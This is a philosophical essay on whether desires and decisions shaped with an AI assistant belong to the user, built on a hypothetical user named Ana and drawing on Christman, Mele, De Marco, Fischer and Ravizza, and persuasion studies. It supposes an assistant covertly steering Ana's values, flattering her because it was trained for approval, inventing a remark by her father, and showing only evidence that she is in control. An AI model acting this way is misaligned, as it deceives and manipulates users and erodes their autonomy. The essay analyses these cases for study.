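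### Conditions on a person's history

John Christman proposed a test that people can apply to themselves. Roughly, a trait or desire is autonomous if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman adapted the idea to patients whose personality changes after deep brain stimulation, a treatment that uses implanted electrodes. In their version, a person is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she is competent and would still accept the trait as part of her life story after sustained, undistorted critical reflection on its history. She need not actually reflect. One could imagine showing Ana the complete log of her conversations and asking whether the wish to be freer of home still seemed to belong in her life.

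*Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* (De Marco, 2019) offers a counterexample. Sharp and Wasserman imagined Generous Jane, whom a surgeon secretly turns into a contented miser and who would be appalled to learn how it happened. De Marco's Sadie has the same operation, but the surgeon also weakens her dislike of acquiring desires in this way. If Sadie learned the truth, she might resent the surgery, but she would not feel alienated from her miserliness. She can still repudiate it, so her competence is intact, and nobody interferes with her reflection. She therefore passes the test, even though the extra manipulation hardly makes the miserliness more her own.

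Sadie's operation is science fiction, but an assistant could have a milder effect of the same kind. After it has served her well for two years, Ana may find nothing strange in its influence on what she cares about. The influence she is supposed to be judging would then partly explain why she doesn't feel alienated. De Marco still keeps the test. He thinks a person's attitude to her own desires probably does matter to how responsible she is, but matters less when the intervention that produced the desires also produced the attitude.

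He argues that the test leaves out control over one's mental life at the time of the change. Mature people can assess their values, endorse them, and keep or modify them accordingly. A process bypasses these capacities if it produces an attitude without engaging them. This condition is not wholly external to the person, contrary to Sharp and Wasserman's complaint, because Sally would have used the values she already had, including her kindness, to assess the new one. The process gave her no chance to do so.

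Bypassing alone cannot settle the matter, since people pick up many attitudes this way. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) borrows an example from Mele. Carl has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It would be odd to excuse Carl for those snacks, since he would have no excuse if the same urge had come from an ordinary appetite.

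Mele therefore asks for much more before he will say that a person is not directly responsible for an act. In the version that De Marco quotes, four things must hold together:

- For years her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed them so that the act attracts her.
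- As a result she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the same bypassing gave her.

The inability in the last clause is the kind Martin Luther reportedly expressed when he said he could do no other. Sally meets all four conditions, but Ana does not, because she always had some desire for the career, her change took two years, and she could still decline the post out of an old love for her father. This does not show that her wish is her own. Mele designed the conditions to identify extreme cases of lost responsibility, and someone who does not meet them all may still have lost a good deal of control.

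### Machine induction

Xiaofei Liu imagines a machine that no one designed or controls, sending out random radio signals where Plum lives. The signals shape his character, values and reasoning, and under their influence he kills White. Philosophers call this machine induction. If Plum still seems not responsible, the reason cannot be a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe such natural-force cases as the typical problem for views that focus on the manipulator.

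Liu instead concludes that Plum is responsible, because he sees no relevant difference between this Plum and an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. He also thinks the case poses a dilemma for anyone who relies on bypassing. If she says the machine removes Plum's responsibility, she must say the same about ordinary causes and give up compatibilism. If she says it doesn't, she must also hold Plum responsible when a manipulator sends identical signals, which is the hard line she wanted to avoid.

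De Marco replies that the two halves of this dilemma depend on different descriptions of the signals. In strong machine induction, the signals suddenly overturn Plum's values, as in Sally's case, and leave nothing of his old self to resist them. A defender of bypassing can deny that he is responsible, because ordinary causes seldom do this to anyone, even in a deterministic universe. In weak machine induction, the signals resemble a provoking remark from a friend, or a dip in attention caused by bad digestion. Plum is then responsible, and saying so isn't very counterintuitive even if a person sends the signals. So the dilemma fails, but strong machine induction remains a problem for anyone who thinks that a manipulator must be involved.

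De Marco grants that many cases fall between these two and suggests that responsibility decreases gradually as the change becomes more severe. He also considers a lifetime of weak signals. If they come from a machine, he sees little reason to excuse Plum, since marketing, product design and nudges already influence people in comparable ways. He is not sure what people will think if a manipulator sends them all to bring about one killing. One could equally describe such a life as a long series of pushes towards murder or as a long series of choices that Plum controlled. De Marco adds that weak influences may amount to a strong one if they accumulate quickly and leave a person no chance to drop the new attitudes, learn to resist them or integrate them with the old ones.

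### Four causes of Ana's new wish

Ana's two years with the assistant are closer to this lifetime of weak influence than to Sally's night. Her wish to be less attached to home could have come about in several ways.

The AI may have persuaded her with reasons. In that case, it correctly points out that her father has told two friends he hopes she will go, and that she resented him for a year after she turned down her last offer. She checks this against what she remembers, argues about the second point and gradually changes her mind.

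Alternatively, the company behind the assistant may have steered her covertly. The assistant mentions home mostly alongside chores and guilt, and the field station alongside praise. These associations build up through repetition, and no single message contains an argument she could reject.

The same thing may happen as a side effect of training. Suppose the company trained the assistant to produce replies that users rate highly. Ana rates cheerful talk about her career higher than reminders about her father, so the assistant gives her more of the cheerful talk. The messages could be identical to those sent under covert steering, although nobody set out to change her.

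Finally, she may have been tired of feeling guilty and asked the assistant to weaken the pull of home through this kind of repeated association, understanding how it would work.

Whether the company intended to change Ana does not determine whether the resulting wish is her own. In both the covert steering and the side effect, she reads the same words, responds in the same way and has the same chances to object. The intention does affect how much the company is to blame. It also tends to make an influence persistent, because someone who wants a result will try another route when one fails. But a system that adjusts itself to Ana's ratings can be persistent too, even if nobody wants the result. And an intention to change her mind need not harm her autonomy, since anyone who gives her honest reasons has that intention too.

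The side effect differs somewhat from Liu's machine, whose signals are random, because Ana's ratings help to select the messages. But that is little reason to say that she shaped herself. When she rates a reply as pleasant, she is expressing her tastes, not using her capacity to assess her values to consider whether to care less about her father.

The four causes are better distinguished by whether they bypassed Ana's judgement. Reasons engaged it, while steering and the side effect mostly bypassed it. The change she asked for bypassed her judgement day by day, but she had used her judgement in deciding to undergo it, and De Marco holds that prior knowledge and consent keep a change from fully bypassing a person's control. But if months of steering had already led Ana to ask for the change, her request would be one more result of the steering.

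However, a definition based on bypassing a person's capacities misses deception. If the assistant invents the remark by Ana's father, she weighs it carefully and uses her capacities fully, but she is reasoning from a falsehood. Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence also covers deception, and an account of AI influence needs to as well.

Irreversibility seems to affect how long a wish remains alien more than whether it was alien to begin with. Sally's murderous values would not be her own that first afternoon even if they were going to fade within a week, and a conviction that Ana reached by good arguments can be her own even if she can never shake it off. Mele did give irreversibility a role in his earlier work. He held that a person does not possess an attitude autonomously if bypassing that she did not arrange leaves her practically unable to shed it. According to De Marco, a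 person can become responsible for acting on an implanted attitude once she has had a proper chance to shed it, resist it or integrate it. In his 2019 paper, he suggests that she does this mainly by assessing the attitude using values she held before the change.

Ana's situation differs from marketing here. Advertisers compete, and people usually think about their purchases away from the advertisement. Ana does much of her reflecting with the assistant, so she reviews her new wish with the source of that wish. If she spent a month at her father's house without the assistant, listened to her old reasons for staying near him and still wished that home had less of a hold on her, the wish would have a much better claim to be her own, even if covert steering had started it. Without such a review, there is good reason to doubt that the wish is her own if bypassing has added up to a substantial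 change.

### What experiments have measured

Language models can change people's opinions, sometimes without presenting an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions from a model set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that posts written with the model expressed more support for that side, and in a survey afterwards those writers' stated opinions leaned the same way.

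A later paper in the same line of work, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended the result to issues such as the death penalty in two experiments with more than 2,500 participants. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. This looks like bypassing, but the evidence is not conclusive, because people who complete a suggested sentence may also be giving themselves reasons.

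Conversation influences people more openly. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. The models persuaded largely by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants were weighing reasons, but some of those reasons were false, as in the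 case of the invented remark.

The closest experimental evidence on the side effect of training comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues. In two studies with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains a model for users' approval could therefore produce these effects without intending to change anyone.

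Whether these are changes in what people want to want depends partly on the theory. A changed opinion about the death penalty may be a small change in a person's values, in Watson's sense, but it is not by itself a change in a second-order desire, and none of these experiments measured second-order desires. The experiments also didn't follow people through anything like Ana's two years. To test for her kind of change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different assistants for months, ask them before and after which of their desires they wished were weaker, and ask again after they had spent a while without the assistant.

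## Responsiveness to reasons when part of the reasoner is artificial

Tests of endorsement and of personal history both concern Ana's desires. Another family of theories concerns how she decides. Suppose all her desires are her own and she endorses them, but she would have sent the same letter even if the institute had been about to close. Something is then wrong with how she decided. On these theories, Ana governs a choice only if the process behind it would have led her to choose differently, given good enough reason.

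John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of reasons-responsiveness in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their subject was moral responsibility rather than autonomy, so meeting their conditions may not be enough for self-government. But it is hard to see how someone could govern her choices without being responsive to reasons, and their test is precise enough to apply to a person who decides with an AI.

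### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility for an action requires guidance control, which means that the action must come from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is the process that actually produces a decision, such as unaided deliberation or deliberation with an AI. Whether the mechanism is the agent's own is a separate condition from whether it is responsive to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini set out the definition of moderate responsiveness clause by clause in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008).

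The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, which means that there are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she recognises that reason. Some of the reasons she can recognise must be moral, and the situations must form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Her mechanism has some receptivity if she would have recognised a price of $5 million as sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would not have recognised a price of $6 million as sufficient reason, and nothing explains the difference, they conclude that she is not responsible for buying the ticket.

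The mechanism must also be at least weakly reactive, which means that in at least one such situation the agent does otherwise for the reason she has recognised. Fischer and Ravizza think one situation is enough because reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to any sufficient reason can react to all of them. They do not claim this about receptivity.

To apply the test, we hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, vary the reasons, and work out what the agent would have done. We use these imagined situations only to learn what the mechanism is like. Fischer and Ravizza do not require that the agent could actually have done otherwise.

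Many critics think weak reactivity is too low a standard for responsibility. Mele gives the example of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he meets the standard. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but add that he may not be to blame, since only something drastic would have made him leave. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was open to a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", on which a reaction to something as remote as a fire might not count. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza say.

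### Ten versions of the offer

Ana's job offer could come in ten versions, each with one added fact that gives her decisive reason to decline. On her own, she would notice four of these facts: the salary is half what she earns now, the work is mostly administration, a friend writes to warn her that the director bullies his staff, or her father has broken his hip. She would miss five others because they are in the appendices, which she never reads: the institute could dismiss her after six months, the visa would allow her only one trip home a year, the grant that pays for the post runs out in the spring, the institute could forbid her to publish, or she would forfeit her pension. She would also miss the tenth, that her father is going blind, because he has told nobody.

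The assistant reads her mail and every attachment, so it finds the four facts she would notice and the five she would miss. Nothing in the mail mentions her father's eyesight. If the assistant recommends declining whenever it finds a decisive fact, and Ana declines whenever she recognises one, she responds correctly in four versions alone and in nine with the assistant.

Ana is arguably moderately responsive to reasons without any help. Fischer and Ravizza's test sets a threshold and does not count correct answers, so the pair can do better than Ana without her failing it. She reacts to four reasons on her own, one of them clearly moral, and her oversights make sense because she misses whatever is in the small print.

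An assistant can respond to many reasons and still do so in a pattern that makes no sense. Suppose it would notice a limit on trips home if the visa rules stated the limit in days, but not if they stated it in weeks. It would resemble the concert-goer who would refuse to pay $5 million for a ticket but would pay $6 million. We can usually explain a person's blind spots by her habits or by what she doesn't want to hear. Someone who relies on an AI may acquire blind spots that no one can explain.

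Compare two Anas who use this assistant. One weighs the facts it shows her and decides for herself. The other would approve anything it recommended. Both decline in the same nine versions, so we have to change the assistant rather than the offer to tell them apart. Suppose it shows all the facts it finds but always recommends accepting. The Ana who weighs the facts still declines in nine versions, while the Ana who approves anything accepts in all ten. If the assistant also withholds the facts, the first Ana has only the four facts she notices herself.

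| What the assistant does | Correct responses by the Ana who weighs the facts | Correct responses by the Ana who approves anything |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the facts and recommends correctly | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shows the facts but always recommends acceptance | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Withholds the facts and always recommends acceptance | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the assistant works properly, both pairs respond to reasons, but in only one of them does Ana consider those reasons herself. When she approves whatever the assistant recommends, a clause about dismissal changes the recommendation and therefore what she does, without her considering what it would mean to lose the job after six months.

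### Which mechanism to hold fixed

Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, but it is not obvious what that mechanism was when Ana accepted the post. If it was Ana alone, the five facts in the appendices would have made no difference. But treating Ana alone as the mechanism seems wrong, because the test is supposed to examine what actually happened, and she did not deliberate alone. Holding only the AI fixed leaves out her approval of the letter. That may be fair in the version of the case where Ana approves anything, but it ignores her contribution in the version where she weighs the facts.

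The remaining candidate is the person and the AI together. Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, give this choice some support. They start from a tradition in which people control their intentional actions by knowing what they are doing. In their example, versions of Clark and Chalmers's Inga and Otto are both driving from New York to Los Angeles. In Missouri, Inga stays on the right road because she has memorised the map, while Otto relies on his notebook. Neither needs to keep the whole journey in mind at every moment, just as a commuter can drive home intentionally while thinking about something else. Some of the knowledge that gives a driver control can therefore be stored, and Carter and Andrada see no good reason to insist that it be stored inside the head.

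If they are right, the assistant could be part of the mechanism even though it is outside Ana's head. But Otto's notebook helps him make a journey he has already decided on, whereas Ana's assistant helps decide where she will go. A device could be part of how she controls the way she carries out a plan even if she did not recognise the reasons for adopting that plan.

Choosing between the candidates is hard because there is no agreed principle for telling one mechanism from another. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of this. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently and ask readers to judge the results. They say a person need not know everything about where a mechanism's inputs come from or how it works inside. They also think it fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone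 has implanted by direct manipulation. Ana's case lies between these two. She reads the assistant's findings on a screen, much as she would read a letter from a lawyer, but the assistant selects and orders them using two years of her mail.

The definition of responsiveness doesn't specify how to describe the mechanism, and different descriptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the Ana who approves anything accepted the post on the advice of an assistant that was working properly. If the mechanism was "deliberating with this assistant as it was that evening", an assistant that always recommends acceptance belongs to a different mechanism, and her ten failures with it are irrelevant. If the mechanism was "doing what an assistant recommends", those failures count against its responsiveness.

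Carl Ginet proposed avoiding the problem by asking whether the agent as she actually was, rather than some mechanism, was responsive to reasons. Fischer welcomed the idea but suspected that the problem would return, since we would still need to know which features belong to "the agent as she actually was". It does return in Ana's case, because to apply Ginet's test we would have to know whether the assistant was one of her features that evening or part of her surroundings, which is the old question of whether she and the assistant form one extended agent.

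### Whether a responsive pair is enough

The simplest answer is that the decision is Ana's own, as far as responsiveness goes, if she and the assistant together respond to reasons. On this view, people can rely on things outside their heads to notice what matters, as they always have, and Ana gets credit for using an assistant that catches her mistakes. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted Fischer and Ravizza's account to AI by asking whether a whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human reasons.

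The best objection is the case of the Ana who approves anything. She and the AI are together as responsive to reasons as the other pair, but we would hardly say that she governed the choice. The problem gets worse as we count more things as part of the system. Kozlovski notes that for a self-driving car, the system includes the vehicle, its operators, other traffic, and the surrounding legal and political arrangements. Such a system could respond very well to reasons while its passenger slept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both that the system be responsive and that some person understand what it can do and appreciate her own responsibility for it.

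A defender can reply that the assistant is part of Ana, so its sensitivity to the small print is hers. Nobody objects that Inga's memory works without supervision. But in *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, edited by Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich, Marco Stier finds that a gap in responsibility remains even when a physician and the software supporting clinical decisions are treated as one coupled cognitive system, as the extended-mind theory suggests. The same seems true of autonomy. If Ana approves anything and the assistant is part of her, then part of her responds to reasons, but her judgement about what those reasons are worth plays no role in what she does.

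Todd and Tognazzini raise another problem, which affects individuals as well as pairs. They imagine Tony, who can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism responds to so many other reasons that it seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, yet he could not have recognised the reason against slapping you. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd gap makes his whole pattern of recognising reasons unintelligible, but then Tony would not be responsible for slapping anyone else either, even though he can recognise their pain as a reason not to.

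One repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing, but they reply that Tony could be unable to recognise a whole type, such as reasons based on pain. They then consider requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that is actually present. Under that requirement, if Ana's father is going blind, the pair's success in nine other versions does not help her, because neither she nor the assistant could detect the reason that should have stopped her.

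### What the person contributes

Perhaps the part of the process that takes place in Ana must itself be responsive to reasons. She need not discover the clause about dismissal, but once she sees it, it must be able to change her mind because of what it means for her life. This condition correctly separates the two Anas and fits Fischer and Ravizza's remark that a person need not know the full origins of the inputs to her reasoning.

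Sensible people often follow expert advice without weighing it, so this requirement might seem too demanding. A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes has not assessed the evidence for it, but she has usually assessed other things, such as whether she wants treatment at all and whether this doctor deserves her trust. Ana has less excuse for letting an expert decide how much the salary matters compared with her father, because that is not a technical question like which antibiotic to take.

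A harder objection is that we have to decide what counts as Ana's contribution, which brings back the problem of individuation. Her contribution leads to a correct response in nine versions if we supply the facts, but in only four if she has to search for them. We can reply by specifying which capacity we are testing. We should show her the facts if we want to know whether she can weigh reasons, but not if we want to know whether she would have found them. Her autonomy depends more on the weighing, though someone who could never notice anything for herself would depend on whoever chose what to show her.

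It is also unclear how responsive her contribution must be, since almost everyone would refuse something. Suppose Ana follows every recommendation but would have refused a post in a war zone. Like Fred with his fire, she reacts to one sufficient reason, and if her few refusals are orderly enough, she may pass the original test. Fischer's spheres suggest a better verdict, on which a refusal in such a remote case is weak evidence of how she handled this offer. There may be no sharp point at which she begins to respond well enough. It is more natural to say that she governs the choice more fully as ordinary reasons, such as a bad clause or a lonely parent, become able to change her decision.

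The assumption that someone who can react to one reason can react to any is also less safe for a pair than for one person. Ana may readily act on reasons she finds but dismiss those the assistant finds, because she resents its reminders about money. The pair then recognises the problem with her pension but does nothing about it. Her reaction to her father's broken hip doesn't show that she could react to the pension problem.

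### Responsiveness to the AI's reliability

Someone who cannot check the facts herself may still respond to evidence about whether the assistant is likely to get them right. On this view, Ana can leave much to the assistant as long as she would stop if it became unreliable. This would explain why relying on a good doctor seems different from obeying a voice on the radio.

Work on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into movement or speech, lends the view some support. Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that, for judging culpability, we should treat action through an interface like action with any complex tool. With ordinary tools, we ask what the user knew about their faults and whether she took care. Rathkopf argues that it is confused to require that we also know whether the interface decoded her intention correctly before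 we can blame her for what it does. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing*, agree that action through an interface is mostly like other action, but stress that the user's control over it is limited. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, see user control as a particular problem when a language model helps to decode speech.

Knowing that a device is fallible may not be enough to control it. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller describes Barry, who moves his artificial arms through an interface that he knows can mistake a plan to act later for an intention to act now. While standing on a skyscraper with a business rival, Barry forms a plan to push the man off on some future occasion. He doesn't think of the interface's fault, and the arms push the man immediately. Terry, who has ordinary arms, forms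 the same plan but abandons it moments later, as Barry would have done. Barry's general knowledge of the fault seems to make the death foreseeable, and Barry therefore more blameworthy than Terry, but the difference between the two men seems to be luck. Miller looks for a way to avoid the conclusion that Barry is more blameworthy.

Barry's knowledge gives him reason to be careful all the time, but he can't tell from it when the device is about to fail. Ana is in a similar position if all she knows is that AI systems make mistakes. She can stop using the assistant or carry on, but she cannot trust it more on one question than another. To be regularly receptive to its reliability, she needs to recognise an understandable range of situations in which it is likely to be wrong.

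A person can have good evidence that an AI system is reliable and still not know the reasons for a particular decision. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who rejects an applicant named April because a hiring program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert, who cannot see its reasoning, justifiably believes that it has no such bias. Kevin Baum and colleagues, whose argument Kozlovski reports, conclude that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination because he lacks the knowledge that accountability requires. He responded to evidence about the program, but nothing about April herself affected his choice.

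A defender of the reliability view can say that Herbert governed his decision to rely on the program, and that people often have to settle for this. This defence is reasonable for the visa rules, which have right answers that Ana can check the assistant's record against. It is less convincing for how much her promise to her father should weigh. There, a reliable assistant would judge as she would on reflection, and she can find out whether it does only by sometimes making the judgement herself.

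Reliability also depends on what the assistant has access to. If Ana understands this, she may let it check her contract and pension, but she will not conclude that her father is well just because it doesn't mention him. She might visit him before she answers the institute, and notice that he no longer reads the newspaper.

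## Taking responsibility for an artificial decision mechanism

A mechanism can respond well to reasons and still not belong to the person whose decision it produces. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, Mary has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon then secretly implants preferences that make her oppose it. The new preferences respond to reasons, since she would change her mind if she saw good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still think she is not responsible for acting on them, at least at first, because the mechanism is not yet hers.

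For this reason, guidance control also requires ownership. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism becomes a person's own partly through a process in her past that they call taking responsibility. This process is the gradual acquisition of certain beliefs, typically during moral education, rather than a declaration. A child scolded for knocking over a glass learns that her actions have effects and that other people may blame her for them. She takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary practical reasoning, so she need not do so again for each decision.

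Fischer restates the three conditions in his 2006 paper:

- Efficacy: the person sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
- Fair target: she accepts that others may fairly respond to how she exercises this agency with attitudes such as gratitude, resentment and blame.
- Evidence: she bases both of these views, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

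If deliberating with an assistant is only practical reasoning with a new source of information, Ana already took responsibility for it when she took responsibility for her practical reasoning as a child. That description is plausible for an assistant that looks up train times, but less so for one that ranks her options, because such an assistant does some of the weighing that she learned to regard as hers. In that case, she probably has to take responsibility for this way of deciding separately.

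### What would count as evidence

To meet the efficacy condition, Ana has to see that what happens when she uses the assistant depends on her. She can see this easily, because the ranking changes when she tells the assistant that she hates flying, and no letter goes out when she rejects a draft. Fischer and Ravizza describe a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat is heading. A user who thinks her corrections make no difference is in a similar position, even if she is wrong.

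The fair-target condition requires Ana to accept that her father may fairly resent her for a decision she reached with the assistant. Her evidence that she is a fair target comes mostly from how other people treat her. If her employer and friends always accept "the program recommended it" as an excuse, she has little reason to think she is one, and they have in effect taught her not to take responsibility for the mechanism.

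Suppose that when Ana installed the assistant, she ticked a box under a sentence that said she was solely responsible for any decision based on its output. This may affect who pays when something goes wrong, but she could have ticked the box without forming either belief. Even if she read the sentence and believed it, she would have learned nothing about how her choices affect the assistant's output.

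Kozlovski makes a similar point about the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a human test driver on board. On the account of human control that Kozlovski discusses, the driver would need to be not only designated as responsible but also properly trained, and the system would have to make it technically feasible for her to act on her responsibility. For Ana, the training might be an hour of changing her stated priorities and watching how the ranking changes.

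Children learn to see their reasoning as their own largely when it goes wrong, but in two years Ana has never seen the assistant make a mistake. Fischer treats the conditions about control separately from those about knowledge, so she can still own the mechanism without knowing how it fails, just as a driver who has never skidded can own her driving. Not knowing may affect whether she is to blame for a particular failure, though. The clean record is good evidence about the assistant only if she would have noticed mistakes. If she never checked for them, she can infer very little from the record, and she may never have tested whether she can overrule the assistant.

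### The update problem

The overnight update that puts the post abroad first could be small. Suppose the assistant scores each option out of ten for career and for home, and takes a weighted average. The post abroad scores 9 for career and 3 for home, while her present job scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, her present job ranks first, by 6.5 to 6. If the update raises the weight on career from 0.5 to 0.6, the post abroad ranks first, by 6.6 to 6.2.

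Mary's case suggests that ownership of an old mechanism does not carry over to whatever replaces it. But the surgeon changed Mary's own preferences, whereas the update changes only what Ana reads. If Ana checks the ranking against her own sense of what matters, she is still reasoning with the help of a fallible adviser, as she did before. If she simply accepts the top-ranked option, someone has replaced weights that play much the same role in her decision as Mary's preferences play in Mary's.

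Some updates create a new mechanism and others do not. If every update did, Ana would have to take responsibility again after each security patch, and by the same standard people would stop owning their reasoning whenever they learned something. If no update did, the company could replace the entire program overnight without affecting her ownership. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the mechanism is new. Raising the weight on career from 0.1 to 0.5 is a change four times as large as the one that reversed Ana's ranking, but it would leave her present job in first place.

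The evidence condition suggests a better rule. Ana's beliefs about deciding with the assistant rest on two years' experience of it. She still owns the mechanism after an update if that experience remains a good guide to how the assistant handles the matters she leaves to it. Otherwise, her beliefs have lost their basis and she has to take responsibility for the mechanism again. Fischer and Ravizza do not propose this rule, and one could read them as requiring good evidence only when the beliefs first form. But on that reading, Ana could still own the mechanism even if the whole program were replaced.

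Fischer and Ravizza allow that Mary could take responsibility for her new preferences, perhaps soon after the surgery, and suggest that this might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. Ana would likewise need to know that the weights had changed. To check, she could give the assistant some of her past decisions again, but she would need to choose close ones. An option that is better for both career and home ranks first whatever the weights are, so twenty easy cases could all come out as before even if the weights had changed.

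If Ana accepted the post because it had moved into first place, she used a mechanism that she had not yet made her own, since nobody had told her about the update.

### Implanted beliefs, sceptics and cheap ownership

A surgeon who can implant Mary's preferences could also implant the belief that she is the source of what they lead her to do. The evidence condition excludes this case because she would not have based the belief on evidence. A critic can then suppose that the surgeon also changes how Mary assesses evidence. An AI assistant could do something similar by reminding Ana of every occasion when she overruled it and leaving out the many when she didn't. She might then conclude from true evidence that she was in charge.

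One could reply that an appropriate basis must include some evidence not selected by the mechanism, such as Ana's own notes or a friend's remark that she never disagrees with the mechanism. This requirement helps with an assistant, but it cannot apply to all reasoning, because people can assess their own reasoning only by using it.

Fischer instead gives weight to when and how directly the interference happens. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes how Fischer uses ownership to explain why Professor Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him directly from moment to moment. But Fischer holds Plum responsible if the manipulators only designed him at the start of his life. By that standard, a view of AI that Ana absorbed as a small child would threaten her ownership less than one the assistant instilled last month. This is uncomfortable because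 a small child is less able to resist, but a stricter standard might mean that nobody owns the outlook they grew up with.

Mele raises a different objection with the example of Phil, who has become convinced that determinism is true and that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he fails the fair-target condition and so is not responsible for anything he does. In 2000 Fischer and Ravizza accepted this result. They argued that resentment and gratitude are responses to a quality, "self-engagement", that they found missing in Phil, in the sailor with the broken rudder and in an addict who takes a drug because he knows that resisting is futile. They added that Phil could still be an appropriate target for similar attitudes, sanctions and incentives.

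By 2006 Fischer was less confident, and was willing to drop the fair-target condition and keep the other two. Ana's case gives him a reason to. Suppose she accepts blame for everything else she does but sincerely says "That was the AI" of any decision made with the assistant. Under the fair-target condition, her refusal is enough to free her from responsibility. The evidence condition doesn't prevent this, because it rules out badly founded acceptance but not badly founded refusal. Without the fair-target condition, she only has to see, on good evidence, that her choices have effects when she uses the assistant, which she can hardly deny after sending the letter.

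Fischer concedes that, without the dropped condition, the account would no longer match the everyday idea of taking responsibility. This mismatch matters little for a theory of autonomy, because the condition is about accountability.

Ownership may still seem too easy to acquire. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that nobody acquires it merely by announcing it, since it depends on beliefs and evidence. But the version of Ana who approves anything might have all the right beliefs on excellent evidence. She knows that her approval has consequences, expects blame if they are bad, and has seen this happen. She therefore owns her habit of approving. It is still a poor way of deciding, but that is a matter for the test of responsiveness.

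### Liability for what the mechanism does

While arranging Ana's move, the assistant mistakenly ends her lease a month early, and her landlord loses a month's rent. She may have to pay him whether or not she owns the mechanism that made the mistake.

Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, distinguish blameworthiness, which requires guidance control, from two other kinds of responsibility for past events. One, which they call accountability, is an obligation to explain what happened, close to Shoemaker's answerability. It requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. If someone having a seizure slaps you, you may ask him why, and the seizure is a good explanation. The other, liability, is an obligation to put things right. On some views, causing the harm is enough to make a person liable, so if the slap injured you, he should call a doctor even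 though he is not to blame. Ana's landlord may likewise ask her for an explanation and for the rent without blaming her.

Ana could own the mechanism and owe nothing if the company has agreed to cover such losses. Ownership by itself also doesn't make her blameworthy for every result. Van de Poel and Sand report that, for Fischer and Ravizza, a person has guidance control over a particular consequence only if she has guidance control over some act and can reasonably be expected to believe that the consequence will or may follow from it. If the assistant had never worked on a contract before, Ana may not meet this condition.

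A person's responsibility can depend on their earlier choices. Fischer and Ravizza discuss pairs of drunk people who are equally out of control, but only one person in each pair is responsible, because of how he got drunk. If Ana had switched off the assistant's requests for confirmation because they annoyed her, her landlord would have better grounds for blaming her.

### Taking responsibility by choice

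In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2011) argues that people can sometimes make themselves responsible by an act of will. This responsibility is for a particular action or event, and a person can take it on afterwards.

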